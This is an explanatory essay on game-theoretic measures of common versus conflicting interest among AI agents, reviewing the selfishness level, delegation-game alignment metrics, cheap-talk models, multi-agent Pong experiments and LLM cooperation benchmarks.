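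The selfishness level also reflects the temptation in Conitzer and Oesterheld's service game, which rewards the agent that chose the lower quality. The correlation between the agents' payoffs is about 0 with eight quality levels and above 0.999 with a thousand. But the selfishness level is 0.5 in both versions, because an agent that drops one step from the top gains 1 and lowers the group's total payoff by 2.

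The other three games from the agenda all have a selfishness level of 0. In the Stag Hunt and the assurance game, the best outcome is already an equilibrium. In Chicken, an outcome in which one driver swerves is an equilibrium, and no other outcome exceeds its total of 2. Apt and Schäfer also give 0 for the Battle of the Sexes, the game that the two friends play. A level of 0 means only that *some* equilibrium has the highest total. Players can still fail to choose that equilibrium, which the measure does not take into account. Hunters can end up with hares, drivers can crash and friends can miss each other.

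Apt and Schäfer considered requiring *every* equilibrium to have the highest total payoff, but thought the resulting measure would not always be meaningful. In the Stag Hunt, for example, when both hunters are after hares, one who switches to the stag alone loses 1.2 and lowers the total by 1.2. No amount of concern for the group would make switching worthwhile, so the stricter measure would be infinite. It would also be infinite for Lewis's game with a possible payoff of −26, even though the players' interests coincide perfectly.

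The measure also gives odd results for games with fully opposed interests. In a constant-sum game, every outcome has the same total payoff, so caring about the total doesn't change anyone's choice. Apt and Schäfer point out that the level is therefore 0 if the game has an equilibrium without randomising, and infinite if it doesn't. Matching pennies has an infinite level, but constant-sum games with such an equilibrium score 0, the same as a game in which two drivers only need to agree on a side of the road.

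The selfishness level also doesn't measure how much the players stand to lose. Apt and Schäfer prove that any positive level can occur with any ratio between the highest total and the total in the best equilibrium. In one of their games, the level is 0.5. Each player gets 1 if both cooperate, and a player who defects alone gets 4/3 and leaves the other with nothing. The only equilibrium is for both to defect, and each player's payoff there can be 0.99 or 0.01 without changing the level. The players lose 1 per cent of what they could have had in the first version and 99 per cent in the second, although the temptation to defect is equally strong in both.

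Like the split into two games, the selfishness level depends on comparing payoffs between players. Multiplying everyone's payoffs by the same number doesn't change it. But doubling only Ben's payoffs in the dilemma raises it from 0.5 to 2, because he now gains 1 by defecting while the total payoff falls by only 0.5.

### Measuring it in learning agents

Nobody can write down the full payoff table for most of the environments in which AI agents learn. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du et al., 2025) estimates a related number, the *self-interest level*, by experiment. Each agent keeps a proportion of its own reward and shares the rest equally among the others. The self-interest level is the largest proportion agents can keep while all of them still prefer to cooperate, so a high level means little sharing is needed. For the agenda's dilemma it is 0.75,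 which matches the quarter that each player would have to hand over.

Willis and colleagues require cooperation to be the better choice whatever the others do, which is stricter than requiring one good equilibrium. Their definition of a social dilemma also requires the group's total to rise whenever any agent switches to cooperating. In the Stag Hunt, an agent who switches to hunting stag alone lowers the total, so the game doesn't qualify. Only the Prisoner's Dilemma qualifies among the agenda's four games. The stricter test therefore avoids the problem of choosing between equilibria partly because the definition excludes the games that have this problem.

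The experiments used neural-network agents in three simulated environments. In the first, agents pick apples from shared patches; in the second, they clean a river so that apples will grow; and in the third, they choose between mushrooms that reward the agent choosing them and mushrooms that reward others. The agents first learned to maximise their own rewards. The experimenters then increased reward sharing in steps and looked for the point at which the group did about as well as it ever would.

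In one environment with seven agents, the group's average total reward was 540 when agents kept 29 per cent of their rewards but 295 when they kept 33 per cent, so the measured level was 0.29. At that level, each agent could still count its own reward two and a half times as heavily as any other agent's.

The results depend on the learning algorithm as well as the game. Independent learners often fail to coordinate even when cooperation would benefit them, so a weak algorithm could make an environment look more competitive than it is. Willis and colleagues tried to limit this by starting with one agent in each environment and gradually adding others. They trained only five sets of agents per environment and tested nine values of s, so the estimates are fairly coarse.

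### Separating alignment from capability

Poor results can come from clashing interests or from a lack of skill. In *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) try to measure the two separately. They consider people who each delegate a decision to an AI agent, such as passengers whose cars choose routes for them.

Two of the four measures concern a single agent: how closely its preferences match its owner's, and how competently it pursues them. The other two concern the group. *Collective alignment* is how similar the agents' preferences are, and *collective capability* is how well the agents overcome their differences.

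Collective alignment is the candidate for a place on the spectrum. To calculate it, we subtract each player's average payoff from all their payoffs, so that the numbers show how much better or worse than average each outcome is. The overall size of these numbers is the strength of the player's preferences. Next we imagine an agent that cares only about the group's total, and measure how far each player's preferences are from that agent's. The formula is

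collective alignment = 1 − (w₁d₁ + w₂d₂)

where w₁ and w₂ are the players' shares of the combined strength, and d₁ and d₂ are their distances from the imaginary agent. A player with stronger preferences therefore counts for more.

In the dilemma, the size of Anna's differences (0.5, −1, 1 and −0.5) is the square root of 2.5, or 1.58. Dividing each difference by this size gives 0.32, −0.63, 0.63 and −0.32. The imaginary agent's numbers are the sum of both players' differences divided by their combined strength of 3.16, which gives 0.32, 0, 0 and −0.32. The distance between the two lists is 0.89. Ben's distance is the same, so collective alignment is 0.11. The definition allows other ways of measuring size and distance, but Sourbut and colleagues use these in their experiments.

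The following table compares all four candidates, using the zero-sum share for the split into two games.

| Game | Correlation | Zero-sum share | Selfishness level | Collective alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1 | 0% | 0 | 1 |
| Friends' meeting | 0.64 | 18% | 0 | 0.57 |
| Stag Hunt | 0.41 | 30% | 0 | 0.46 |
| One-sided assurance | 0.33 | 34% | 0 | 0.43 |
| Chicken | 0.20 | 40% | 0 | 0.37 |
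| Prisoner's Dilemma | −0.60 | 80% | 0.5 | 0.11 |
| Matching pennies | −1 | 100% | Infinite | 0 |

Three of the columns rank the games in the same order, but they aren't independent evidence that the order is right. When both players' preferences are equally strong, collective alignment equals 1 − √((1 − r)/2), where r is the correlation. It is therefore misleading in the same cases as the correlation. The rearranged dilemma scores 0.11, and adding the sabotage option to the original dilemma raises its score to 0.91.

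Sourbut and colleagues considered counting only the outcomes that could occur in equilibrium. They decided against it because the equilibria depend on the agents' skill, and they wanted to measure alignment separately from skill. In their view, a game's outcome doesn't change how far the players' preferences agree.

They also accept that rescaling one player's payoffs changes the score. Doubling Ben's payoffs in the dilemma raises collective alignment from 0.11 to 0.20, and tripling his payoffs in matching pennies gives a score of 0.25. So a game in which one player always wins at the other's expense can count as more aligned than the dilemma. This happens because the score measures alignment with the group's total, and the player with stronger preferences has more influence on that total.

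The dilemma differs from its rearranged version in how much collective capability can improve the outcome. If each agent is individually competent, collective capability is measured from 0, when the group does no better than in its worst equilibrium, to 1, when it reaches the highest total. In the dilemma, each player gets a payoff of 0 in the only equilibrium and could have had 1, so a lot depends on whether the agents can make promises or set up rules. In the rearranged game, the only equilibrium is already the best outcome. The Stag Hunt has the same gap between its worst equilibrium and its highest total as the dilemma, despite its much higher alignment.

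### What alignment guarantees

The main theorem gives an upper limit on how far the owners' average payoff can fall below the best available. One term in the limit grows as agents' preferences diverge from their owners', and another grows as the agents become less capable, individually or together. A remainder term covers cases in which the agents give one owner's wishes more weight than the owners' own payoffs would, and it is zero if the agents all have the same preferences.

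A separate bound concerns collective alignment. Even perfectly capable agents can't always give everyone their favourite outcome. If "ideal" is the average payoff that players would get if each could have their favourite outcome at the same time, and "best" is the highest average that is actually possible, then

ideal − best ≤ K × average strength × (1 − collective alignment)

where K depends on how we measure distance and is 1 for the method used above. In the dilemma, the ideal is 1.5 and the best is 1, a gap of 0.5. The bound allows a gap of up to 1.41. In the Stag Hunt there is no gap, because both hunters like the same outcome best, but the bound allows 0.85. So the bound is correct but loose for these games, and it becomes tight only as alignment approaches 1.

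Even then, collective alignment guarantees only that a good outcome exists. Sourbut and colleagues prove that when agents have almost perfect collective alignment, follow their owners' wishes exactly and choose flawlessly as individuals, the game's only equilibrium can still be close to the worst possible result. In Conitzer and Oesterheld's service game with a thousand quality levels, for example, collective alignment is 0.99 and the agents could get 1,001 each, but in the only equilibrium they get 2 each.

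Sourbut and colleagues also ran simulations in which they varied one of the four measures at a time, holding the others at 0.9, and generated 25 random games at each step, with about ten outcomes per game. The owners did better as each measure increased. In these small games, alignment made more difference than capability, and low collective alignment limited how well the owners could do even when the other measures were high. The general pattern held in games with up to a thousand outcomes, although the bounds became looser.

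These simulations calculated which outcomes were consistent with a given level of capability and averaged the owners' payoffs over them. No agent made any decisions, so the results illustrate the mathematics but can't show whether a game's alignment predicts what real agents will do.

A second set of simulations tested whether an observer could estimate the measures from a sample of outcomes and payoffs. Alignment was far easier to estimate than capability. An observer can compare the agents' payoffs in whatever outcomes occur, but can't judge how well the agents did without knowing what else they could have achieved.

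### Rating a player's conduct

Vanessa Kosoy, another AI safety researcher, answered Turner's question by rating what a player does instead of comparing the two players' payoffs. To find how aligned Ben is with Anna, we hold her strategy fixed and ask how good his choice is for her compared with his other options:

(Anna's payoff − the least Ben could have given her) / (the most he could have given her − the least)

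In the dilemma, Ben scores 0 if he defects, 1 if he cooperates, and 0.7 if he cooperates 70 per cent of the time. Rescaling either player's payoffs doesn't change the scores, so the measure passes the test that most of the others fail. The two players can also have different scores. If Anna swerves in Chicken and Ben drives straight, she scores 1 and he scores 0.

Turner accepted this as a solution. But another participant in the discussion objected that Kosoy had answered a different question, because her formula measures how a player behaves, not the incentives the game creates. The formula doesn't include Ben's own payoffs. If he deliberately loses at matching pennies, he scores 1, even though the game is zero-sum.

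Kosoy suggested bringing Ben's payoffs back in by assuming that he chooses whatever is best for himself. He then scores 0 in a zero-sum game and 1 in a game where the players always receive the same payoff, as Turner wanted. But the formula divides 0 by 0 when Ben's choice makes no difference to Anna. This happens in matching pennies if she tosses her coin, since she averages 0 whatever he does. It also happens in the Stag Hunt if she hunts hares.

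Scores in between can be misleading too. In the rearranged dilemma, the only equilibrium gives each player a payoff of 1 and is the best outcome for the pair. Ben scores 1 because his other option would have left Anna with nothing. Anna scores 0 because she could have given Ben 1.5 by accepting −0.5 herself.

Kosoy's measure is useful for judging whether an assistant served its user well in a particular negotiation. A developer who needs to know in advance whether two assistants are likely to cooperate would have to predict their behavior before calculating a score.

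## Does behaviour change gradually as interests diverge?

If cooperation declined steadily as interests diverged, even an imperfect measure of common interest would help a developer predict how well two assistants will cooperate. If behaviour instead changes suddenly at certain points, the developer needs to know which side of each point a game is on, and sorting failures into kinds has a practical use.

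A fair test varies only how far interests diverge, and keeps things such as the players, their options and what they know the same. Comparing the Stag Hunt with the Prisoner's Dilemma isn't a fair test, because the games differ in their equilibria as well as in their degree of common interest.

### A meeting place and a growing disagreement

Anna still prefers the café and Ben the park, but the strength of their preferences can now vary. Each gets 1 for meeting at the other's favourite place, 1 + d for meeting at their own, and nothing if they miss each other.

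| | Ben: café | Ben: park |
|---|---|---|
| **Anna: café** | 1 + d, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Anna: park** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 + d |

This is the driving game with new labels when d is 0, and the friends' game when d is 1. Both meetings are equilibria at every d, and there is a third equilibrium in which each player chooses at random.

To find the third, suppose Anna goes to the café with probability p. On average Ben gets p at the café and (1 − p)(1 + d) at the park. He is willing to randomise only if these are equal, which makes p equal to (1 + d)/(2 + d). The game looks the same from Ben's side, so he goes to the park with that probability too. The friends miss each other when both go to their own favourite or both go to the other's, so

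chance of missing = ((1 + d)² + 1) / (2 + d)² = 1/2 + d² / (2(2 + d)²)

| d | Each goes to own favourite | They miss each other | Payoff correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 1 |
| 0.1 | 52% | 50.1% | 0.99 |
| 1 | 67% | 56% | 0.64 |
| 3 | 80% | 68% | 0.16 |

The failure rate never jumps. At first it hardly changes, because as the friends become more stubborn, evenings when both insist become more common at almost the same rate as evenings when both give way become rarer.

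Under the 2025 report's strict definition, the failure stops being miscoordination as soon as d rises above 0, although a d of 0.1 adds only about one missed meeting in 900 evenings. The friends miss each other half the time with no disagreement, and disagreement can add at most another half, however large d becomes. It therefore never causes most of the misses, so we can't define conflict as beginning where it does. A border at "approximately the same" objectives would have to be a convention, since the formula has no threshold.

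The formula describes only one of three equilibria, though. Friends who reach either of the other two never miss each other, whatever d is.

In other games, a small change in payoffs does have an abrupt effect in theory. In the agenda's Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation pays each player 1, mutual defection pays each 0, and a player who defects alone gets 1.5 while the other gets −0.5. If the payoff for defecting alone is 0.9 instead of 1.5, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium, as in the Stag Hunt. If it is 1.1, the only equilibrium is mutual defection. Raising this payoff from 0.9 to 1.1 moves the payoff correlation only from −0.25 to −0.41, but it lowers the best payoff each player can get in equilibrium from 1 to 0.

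Even this change could look gradual to someone watching real players. While t is below 1, Anna should cooperate only if her confidence that Ben will cooperate is at least 0.5/(1.5 − t). This threshold is 50 per cent when t is 0.5, 83 per cent when t is 0.9 and 98 per cent when t is 0.99. Among players who trust each other to different degrees, cooperation would therefore decline well before t reached 1.

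### Messages that become vaguer

Dafoe and colleagues claim that cheap talk generally works better as preferences become more aligned. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) contains an economic model with an exact version of this claim. The model fits the agenda's example of an investor and an entrepreneur well.

Suppose the entrepreneur knows the quality of her project, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The investor wants to invest an amount equal to the quality. The entrepreneur wants him to invest b more than that. Each player's loss is the square of the difference between the actual investment and the one that player wanted. The entrepreneur can say anything, and what she says does not itself add to her loss.

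The investor can't rely on precise claims. If b is 0.1 and he believes whatever he hears, an entrepreneur with a project of quality 0.5 will say 0.6. He will learn to discount her claims, and she will then exaggerate more. But vague claims can still be credible. Suppose she says "weak" when the quality is below 0.3 and "strong" when it is above, and he invests the middle of each range, 0.15 or 0.65. At a quality of exactly 0.3, she would like an investment of 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both, so either message is equally good for her. Below 0.3 she does better with "weak", and above it with "strong", so she never gains by lying.

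For this to work, each range has to be wider than the one below it by 4b. That limits how many ranges fit between 0 and 1, so there can be N distinguishable messages only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1. The next table also shows how much of the investor's original uncertainty (measured by the variance) remains with the largest possible number of messages.

| b | Most messages possible | Uncertainty remaining |
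|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 4% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 19% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 37% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 73% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 100% |

A single message tells the investor nothing, so talk is useless from 0.25 onwards.

The number of messages falls in steps, but the investor's uncertainty rises smoothly because a message disappears only after the range it covers has shrunk to nothing. With two messages, the range covered by "weak" is 0.5 − 2b wide, so it shrinks from 0.3 when b is 0.1 to 0.02 when b is 0.24. By then the entrepreneur calls almost every project strong, so the investor loses very little when the entrepreneur stops saying "weak".

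The last step also comes surprisingly early, while the players' interests still partly agree. Even when b is 0.25, both want better projects to receive more money. The point at which talk fails therefore lies inside the mixed-motive class, and neither the 2020 agenda nor the 2025 report draws a boundary there.

The table gives upper limits. At every b there is also an equilibrium in which the investor ignores what he hears, so the theory doesn't guarantee that talk will work, even when interests coincide.

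*Emergent Communication under Competition* (2021) tested programs that learn by trial and error in a similar game. Earlier machine learning research had found only negative results for communication between competitive agents that used standard learning methods. In the game, a sender knew a position on a circle and sent a message to a receiver, who then chose a position. The two players' targets were a fixed angle apart. At 0 degrees their interests were identical, and at 180 degrees moving towards one player's target always meant moving away from the other's.

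Communication declined as the angle grew. The paper describes it as "proportional to cooperation", which is a spectrum in the plainest sense.

The learning agents' behaviour changed more gradually than equilibrium theory would suggest. On a line, each range can be 4b longer than the one before it until the line ends. On a circle, the last range is next to the first, so the ranges can't keep growing all the way around, and perfectly rational players could not communicate at any angle above 0. The learning agents still communicated at moderate angles, probably because they never learned to exploit each other as thoroughly as the theory assumes.

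A message can also influence a receiver without helping it, so *Emergent Communication under Competition* distinguishes communication from manipulation. An observer who checked only whether messages changed the receiver's choices could mistake deception for cooperation, and this mistake becomes more likely as interests diverge.

### Small differences in human experiments

When people can't communicate with each other, they often coordinate on a focal point, such as the best-known building in a city. The meeting-place formula leaves out focal points, since the café and the park differ only in their payoffs.

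In *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008) tested whether an obvious choice still helps when players disagree slightly about where to meet. In one game, each participant imagined playing with a randomly chosen University of Chicago student and had to choose a skyscraper in Chicago (instructions in the web appendix). The players' payoffs were equal in one version of the game, but in another they were unequal, so the players preferred different meeting places.

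*The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* reports that players often coordinated on the option with the more prominent label when payoffs were equal. But when the payoffs differed even slightly, labels lost much of their effect and players frequently failed to coordinate.

Equilibrium theory doesn't explain this drop. It is an equilibrium for both players to go to the famous building, whether or not one of them slightly prefers the other. And if they were randomising all along, a tiny difference in payoffs should hardly have changed the failure rate.

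Crawford and colleagues suggest that the explanation may be *level-k* reasoning, in which people think only a few steps ahead. Suppose Anna assumes that Ben hasn't thought about her at all and has a 60 per cent chance of going to his favourite place, the park. If d is 0.1, she expects a payoff of 0.44 from the café and 0.6 from the park, so she goes to the park. If Ben reasons the same way, he goes to the café, and they miss each other because each has gone to the other's favourite. If d is 1, Anna expects 0.8 from the café and 0.6 from the park, so each goes to their own favourite and they miss each other again.

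Suppose instead that Ben thinks one step further than Anna and works out where she will go. He goes there too, and they meet. If Anna also takes the extra step, they miss each other. So in this example they meet only if they reason to different depths.

With these numbers, the players who think one step ahead all reverse their choices when d passes 0.5, but two of them playing together fail completely both below and above that point. The failure rate can therefore stay almost the same even when people completely reverse their choices. This pattern may be why Crawford and colleagues found that failures varied with the size of the payoff difference in "intricate ways".

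In a later experiment, Parravano and Poulsen (2015) found that higher stakes led more people to coordinate on the prominent label when payoffs were symmetric, but made no difference when payoffs were asymmetric. Coordination in the asymmetric games stayed close to the levels that both the mixed equilibrium and the level-k model predict.

Multiplying every payoff by the same number doesn't change the degree of common interest, and in theory it shouldn't change anyone's choice. In practice, it helped players who had no preference between meeting places but not players who disagreed about where to meet. This difference is some of the best evidence for treating failures with and without conflicting interests as separate kinds.

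The human experiments therefore support the strict definition, even though it seemed pedantic in the formula. Most of the damage seems to occur when interests first diverge slightly, rather than as they diverge further. But the experiments don't establish a true break at 0, since a very steep but continuous change would produce the same results. They also cover only people who choose once and can't communicate beforehand.

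### Pong from competition to cooperation

*Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, 2015) describes an early test of how behaviour changes between the two ends of the spectrum. It used the video game Pong, in which two players each move a paddle up and down and try to hit a ball past the other. Each paddle was controlled by a separate neural network, which received only the screen image as input and learned from its own rewards.

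The agent that lost the ball always received −1. The experimenters varied the reward for scoring from 1, which makes the game zero-sum, to −1, which penalises both agents equally whenever the ball goes out. They trained agents at nine reward values and then had them play ten games at each.

| Reward for scoring | Touches per point | Frames before serving |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.2 | 114 |
| 0.75 | 7.6 | 129 |
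| 0.5 | 6.9 | 148 |
| 0.25 | 4.5 | 276 |
| 0 | 4.3 | 408 |
| −0.25 | 5.2 | 449 |
| −0.5 | 6.2 | 433 |
| −0.75 | 410 | 592 |
| −1 | 655 | 393 |

The agent that has just scored has to serve by pressing a button, which restarts the game. If it never serves on purpose, its occasional random actions restart the game after a little over 400 frames on average. The agents became steadily more reluctant to serve as the reward fell from 1 to 0, and at 0 and below they never served on purpose.

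This makes sense. With a reward of 0.5 for winning a point, an agent that is equally likely to win or lose the next one has an expected reward of −0.25, but it may still gain by serving when its opponent is badly placed. With a reward of 0 or below, it cannot gain from any point.

A reward of 0 is also the border between two classes of game. Above it, the agents rank the possible results of a rally in opposite orders, because each most wants to score and least wants to concede. Below it, both most want the rally never to end, although they disagree about who should score if it does. Serving behaviour therefore changed gradually up to the border between the two classes and stopped changing there.

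Rally length changed quite differently. The number of touches fell from about 7 to about 4 as the reward dropped to 0, then recovered slightly. Between rewards of −0.5 and −0.75, it rose from 6 to 410. The agents had learned to both move to the top edge of the screen and pass the ball straight back and forth, sometimes indefinitely.

The rewards change gradually between those two values. *Multiagent cooperation and competition with deep reinforcement learning* (2017), the journal version of the paper, explains that an endless rally is the best result whenever the reward for scoring is negative. But an agent that expects to lose the ball eventually may prefer to score first and take the smaller penalty. Scoring instead of conceding saves it 0.75 when the reward is −0.25, but only 0.25 when the reward is −0.75. The temptation to score shrinks steadily, and behaviour changes abruptly once the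 temptation is weak enough for the agents to learn to keep the ball in play.

An average can also make the change look smoother than it was. At −0.75 the standard deviation was 535 touches, more than the average of 410, and Tampuu and colleagues note that in two games at that value the agents never reached the cooperative arrangement. The average combines very long rallies with ordinary ones, so it isn't typical of either.

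The position of the jump probably depends more on the learning method than on Pong. Tampuu and colleagues thought that agents with more accurate estimates of their future rewards might cooperate at higher values. They describe only one trained pair for each value, so the jump could have appeared elsewhere if they had trained new pairs.

### The return on a shared fund

*Public goods games* let an experimenter vary the degree of common interest among more than two players. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) gave such a game to language models. In each round, three copies of a model each chose whether to put 10 into a shared fund or keep it. The experimenters multiplied the fund by a return r and divided it equally among all three, including any that had contributed nothing.

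An agent gets back only a third of what its contribution produces, so contributing 10 costs it 6.33 at a return of 1.1, 3.33 at 2.0 and 0.33 at 2.9. At a return of 1, the fund would only move money between agents and the game would be constant-sum, while at 3 contributing would cost nothing. The three returns cover most of the range between these two cases, and the correlation between any two agents' payoffs rises across them from −0.49 to 0 to 0.47.

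Standard theory predicts that agents who care only about their own payoffs will contribute nothing when the return is below 3 and everything when it is above 3. Repeating the game doesn't change this when everyone knows which round is last, as the agents did here. With a return below 3, nobody has a reason to contribute in the tenth round, which removes the reason to contribute in the ninth, and so on back to the first.

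The models' behaviour changed more gradually than that. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large, all released in 2024, contributed more often when the return was higher, in both English and Vietnamese. Around 40 to 60 per cent contributed at the start, but contributions declined over the ten rounds.

The result weakly supports a spectrum. With only three returns, it is hard to distinguish a steady rise from a step, and the averages come from only six to ten runs per model. Instructions also had a large effect. Agents told to be selfish contributed at most about 2 per cent of the time, so a developer could not predict contributions well from the return alone.

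Huynh and colleagues also changed the stakes without changing the degree of common interest, by multiplying every payoff in a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma by 0.1, 1 or 10. GPT-4o became more selfish as the payoffs shrank, Mistral Large became more selfish as they grew, and Claude 3.5 Haiku showed no consistent pattern. No measure based on payoff correlation could explain these differences, because the correlation was the same throughout.

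Some of them may be misunderstandings, since an agent that misreads the game can look hostile. The numbers in this game were penalties, which the agents were supposed to keep low. Huynh and colleagues suspect that Claude, when playing in Vietnamese with the smallest numbers, tried to maximise its penalties.

### Seven games for identical players

Researchers have tested more recent models on a wider range of games, but mostly in studies that compare one named game with another. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on seven two-player games and three control games. Each model played against an independent copy of itself. Each copy made a single choice, couldn't communicate with the other, and was told only that it was playing against the same model. The games had two to ten options and 12 to 30 trials each. The study covered about 53,000 plays, including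 games between teams.

Sinishaw and colleagues asked each copy to assign a probability to every option, then calculated the pair's expected total payoff. They scored this total on a scale where 1 is the best possible total, 0 is the total in the worst symmetric equilibrium, and −1 is the worst possible total.

The two commercially hosted models did best. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash reached the best possible total in five of the seven games. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.86 and 1 in four games, but only 0.47 to 0.60 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the public goods game and the Battle of the Sexes. All three of these games involve a substantial conflict of interest, so Luna's results fit the idea of a spectrum fairly well.

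The 11 smaller models, whose weights are public, did not show a gradual change in behaviour as interests diverged. Most of them scored between 0.2 and 0.65 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Several scored below −0.5 in *anti-coordination*, a game in which both players gain by choosing different options, even though their interests coincide completely.

Suppose Anna and Ben want to leave a room quickly and there are two doors, each wide enough for only one person. Both get out quickly if they choose different doors.

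| | Ben: left door | Ben: right door |
|---|---|---|
| **Anna: left door** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Anna: right door** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

Swapping the names of Ben's two options turns this into the driving game without changing the payoffs, the equilibria or the correlation of 1. Every measure of common interest that depends only on payoffs gives the two games the same value, and failure in either would count as miscoordination under the 2025 report's definition. But two copies of a model that tend to pick the same option will succeed at driving and block each other at the doors.

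Sinishaw and colleagues conclude that the type of game matters more than the size of the model. They say that copies do well in "common-interest" games, among which they include the public goods game, and badly in games where the players have to differ. But the public goods game contains a real conflict of interest and anti-coordination games contain none, so whether the players have to differ is a more useful distinction than whether they share interests. Identical agents benefit when the same choice by both leads to a good result.

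This also explains why identical copies can do well in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If Anna is certain that Ben will reason exactly as she does, she may conclude that they will either both cooperate or both defect, and so cooperate, because mutual cooperation is better. That reasoning fails if Ben is a different model with different habits. Scores from identical copies therefore can't show how well two companies' assistants would cooperate.

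The Battle of the Sexes lies between these cases, because copies that reason the same way will go to different places if each chooses the one it prefers. Gemma 4 e4B, a small model from Google, scored −0.88 in this game, close to the worst possible score. Scores in Chicken also varied widely, from −0.21 to 0.76.

The scores are not directly comparable across games, since 0 means something different in each. In the driving game it means meeting half the time, while in the Prisoner's Dilemma it means both defect, so even a little cooperation gives a positive score. A negative score in anti-coordination is still a clear failure, because it means a model did worse than players who choose at random.

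Adding options made little difference in the two-player games but mattered much more in games between teams of two or three agents. For example, Gemma 4 e4B's score in a team coordination game fell from 0.13 with two options to −0.12 with three. Sinishaw and colleagues suggest that a team member has to consider many more combinations when each teammate has another option. They didn't test the hosted models on team games because of the cost.

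A second benchmark, *M3-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026), covers more situations and larger models. It tested 11 models and 50 people on 24 mixed-motive tasks, each with and without communication. The tasks have four levels. The first has single encounters between two players, the second repeats them, the third involves groups, and the fourth adds private information and hidden roles.

Eight of the 11 models had higher behaviour scores in the Prisoner's Dilemma than in the Stag Hunt, which has much more common interest by most measures. GPT-5.1, for example, scored 97 out of 100 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 94 in the Stag Hunt, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 95 and 92. This suggests that a game's place on the spectrum poorly predicts a model's score. It doesn't show that the Prisoner's Dilemma is easier, because the gaps are small and each task has its own scoring rules.

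Average scores fell more clearly between the levels. Between the first and fourth levels, GPT-5.1's behaviour score dropped from 93 to 86, and Kimi-K2 Thinking's dropped from 87 to 74. But the levels differ in the number of players and what the players know, as well as in payoffs. Xie and colleagues designed them to introduce different sources of social difficulty, not to measure the effect of diverging interests alone.

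These two benchmarks are good evidence that the type of game matters, but they can't show what happens when only the degree of common interest changes. The meeting-place game would be a simple way to test this. Sinishaw and colleagues built a generator that produces games with adjustable payoffs, so they could give the same models the same two places with d set to 0, 0.1, 1 and 3. If the models resemble the people in the Chicago experiment, they will meet less often as d rises, and most of the drop will occur between 0 and 0.1. A steady decline across all four values would be evidence for a spectrum. The experiment should also pair different models with each other, since two copies of the same model can meet every time just because both tend to choose the first place listed.

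## Opposed interests, larger groups and third parties

The meeting-place game never reaches the opposed end of the spectrum, because however large d becomes, Anna and Ben would both rather meet somewhere than miss each other. Dafoe and colleagues, in the 2020 agenda, and Hammond and colleagues, in the 2025 report, agree that there is no room for cooperation at that end, but they disagree about which games belong there. Dafoe and colleagues place there the games in which any increase in one player's payoff comes with a decrease in the other's. Hammond and colleagues equate completely opposed objectives with constant-sum games.

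### Reversed rankings and constant sums

In a game with the outcomes (3, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 3), Anna and Ben rank the outcomes in opposite orders, so their interests conflict purely in the 2020 sense. But the payoffs add up to 3, 2 and 3, so the game would count as mixed-motive under the 2025 scheme. As in the earlier dispute over a whole prize, both would gain from a binding agreement to toss a coin. A toss between (3, 0) and (0, 3) gives each player 1.5 on average, compared with 1 from the middle outcome.

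The players could also gain without sharing a coin. Suppose the outcomes come from this table.

| | Ben: left | Ben: right |
|---|---|---|
| **Anna: top** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Anna: bottom** | 1, 1 | 0, 3 |

Anna does better with top whatever Ben does, and Ben does better with right, so each gets 1. If each privately tosses a coin instead, all four cells are equally likely and each player averages 1.25. But if Ben tosses a coin and Anna sticks to top, she averages 2 and he averages 0.5. The choice between tossing a coin and playing the safe option is therefore a Prisoner's Dilemma, even though the 2020 definition implies that cooperation is impossible in this game.

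Like the payments that Dafoe and colleagues describe, a shared coin toss creates common interest between players with opposed rankings. It also complicates the 2025 definition of conflict. No cell of the table is better for both players than (1, 1), so that outcome is inefficient only if random mixtures of outcomes count, and Hammond and colleagues don't specify whether they do.

The two definitions agree once the first one covers random choices. In *A Note on Strictly Competitive Games* (2009), Adler, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou considered two-player games in which any change in what the players do, including the odds with which they randomise, either leaves both players' average payoffs unchanged or raises one and lowers the other. They proved that every such game is a zero-sum game with rescaled payoffs. The game theorist Robert Aumann had asserted this and textbooks had repeated it,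 but the three knew of no published proof.

One of their two proofs is short. It rescales each player's payoffs to run from 0 to 1. Anna's best outcome must be Ben's worst, and her worst must be his best, so the payoffs add up to 1 in both outcomes. Suppose they don't add up to 1 everywhere, and take the outcome whose total is furthest from 1. Anna and Ben can each randomise between their strategies in the two extreme outcomes until Anna's average payoff equals her payoff in that furthest outcome. Ben's average must then equal his payoff there, because their interests are opposed and his payoff can't change while hers stays the same. The mixture's total is therefore just as far from 1. But the mixture averages over several outcomes, and at least one of them has a total of exactly 1, so its total must be closer to 1, which is a contradiction.

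The theorem gives a simple test for two players. On the 0-to-1 scale, the three outcomes above become (1, 0), (1/3, 1/3) and (0, 1), and the middle one adds up to only 2/3, so the players can gain together. Matching pennies passes the test even with Ben's payoffs tripled. *Two-Person Adversarial Games are Zero-Sum* (2024) proves a more general version of the theorem. *“Zero Sum” is a misnomer*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests the name "completely adversarial" for games in which no possible outcome is better for both players than another.

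### Three players and a fixed total

With three players, a constant sum no longer rules out cooperation. Suppose Anna, Ben and Carol divide £1 by majority vote, starting from a third each. Anna and Ben can vote for a half each and leave Carol with nothing. Carol can then offer Ben 60p and keep 40p for herself. No division is stable, because the other two players can always vote to take the share of anyone who has one. Every division is Pareto-efficient because the total never changes, but a player still needs a partner to get anything.

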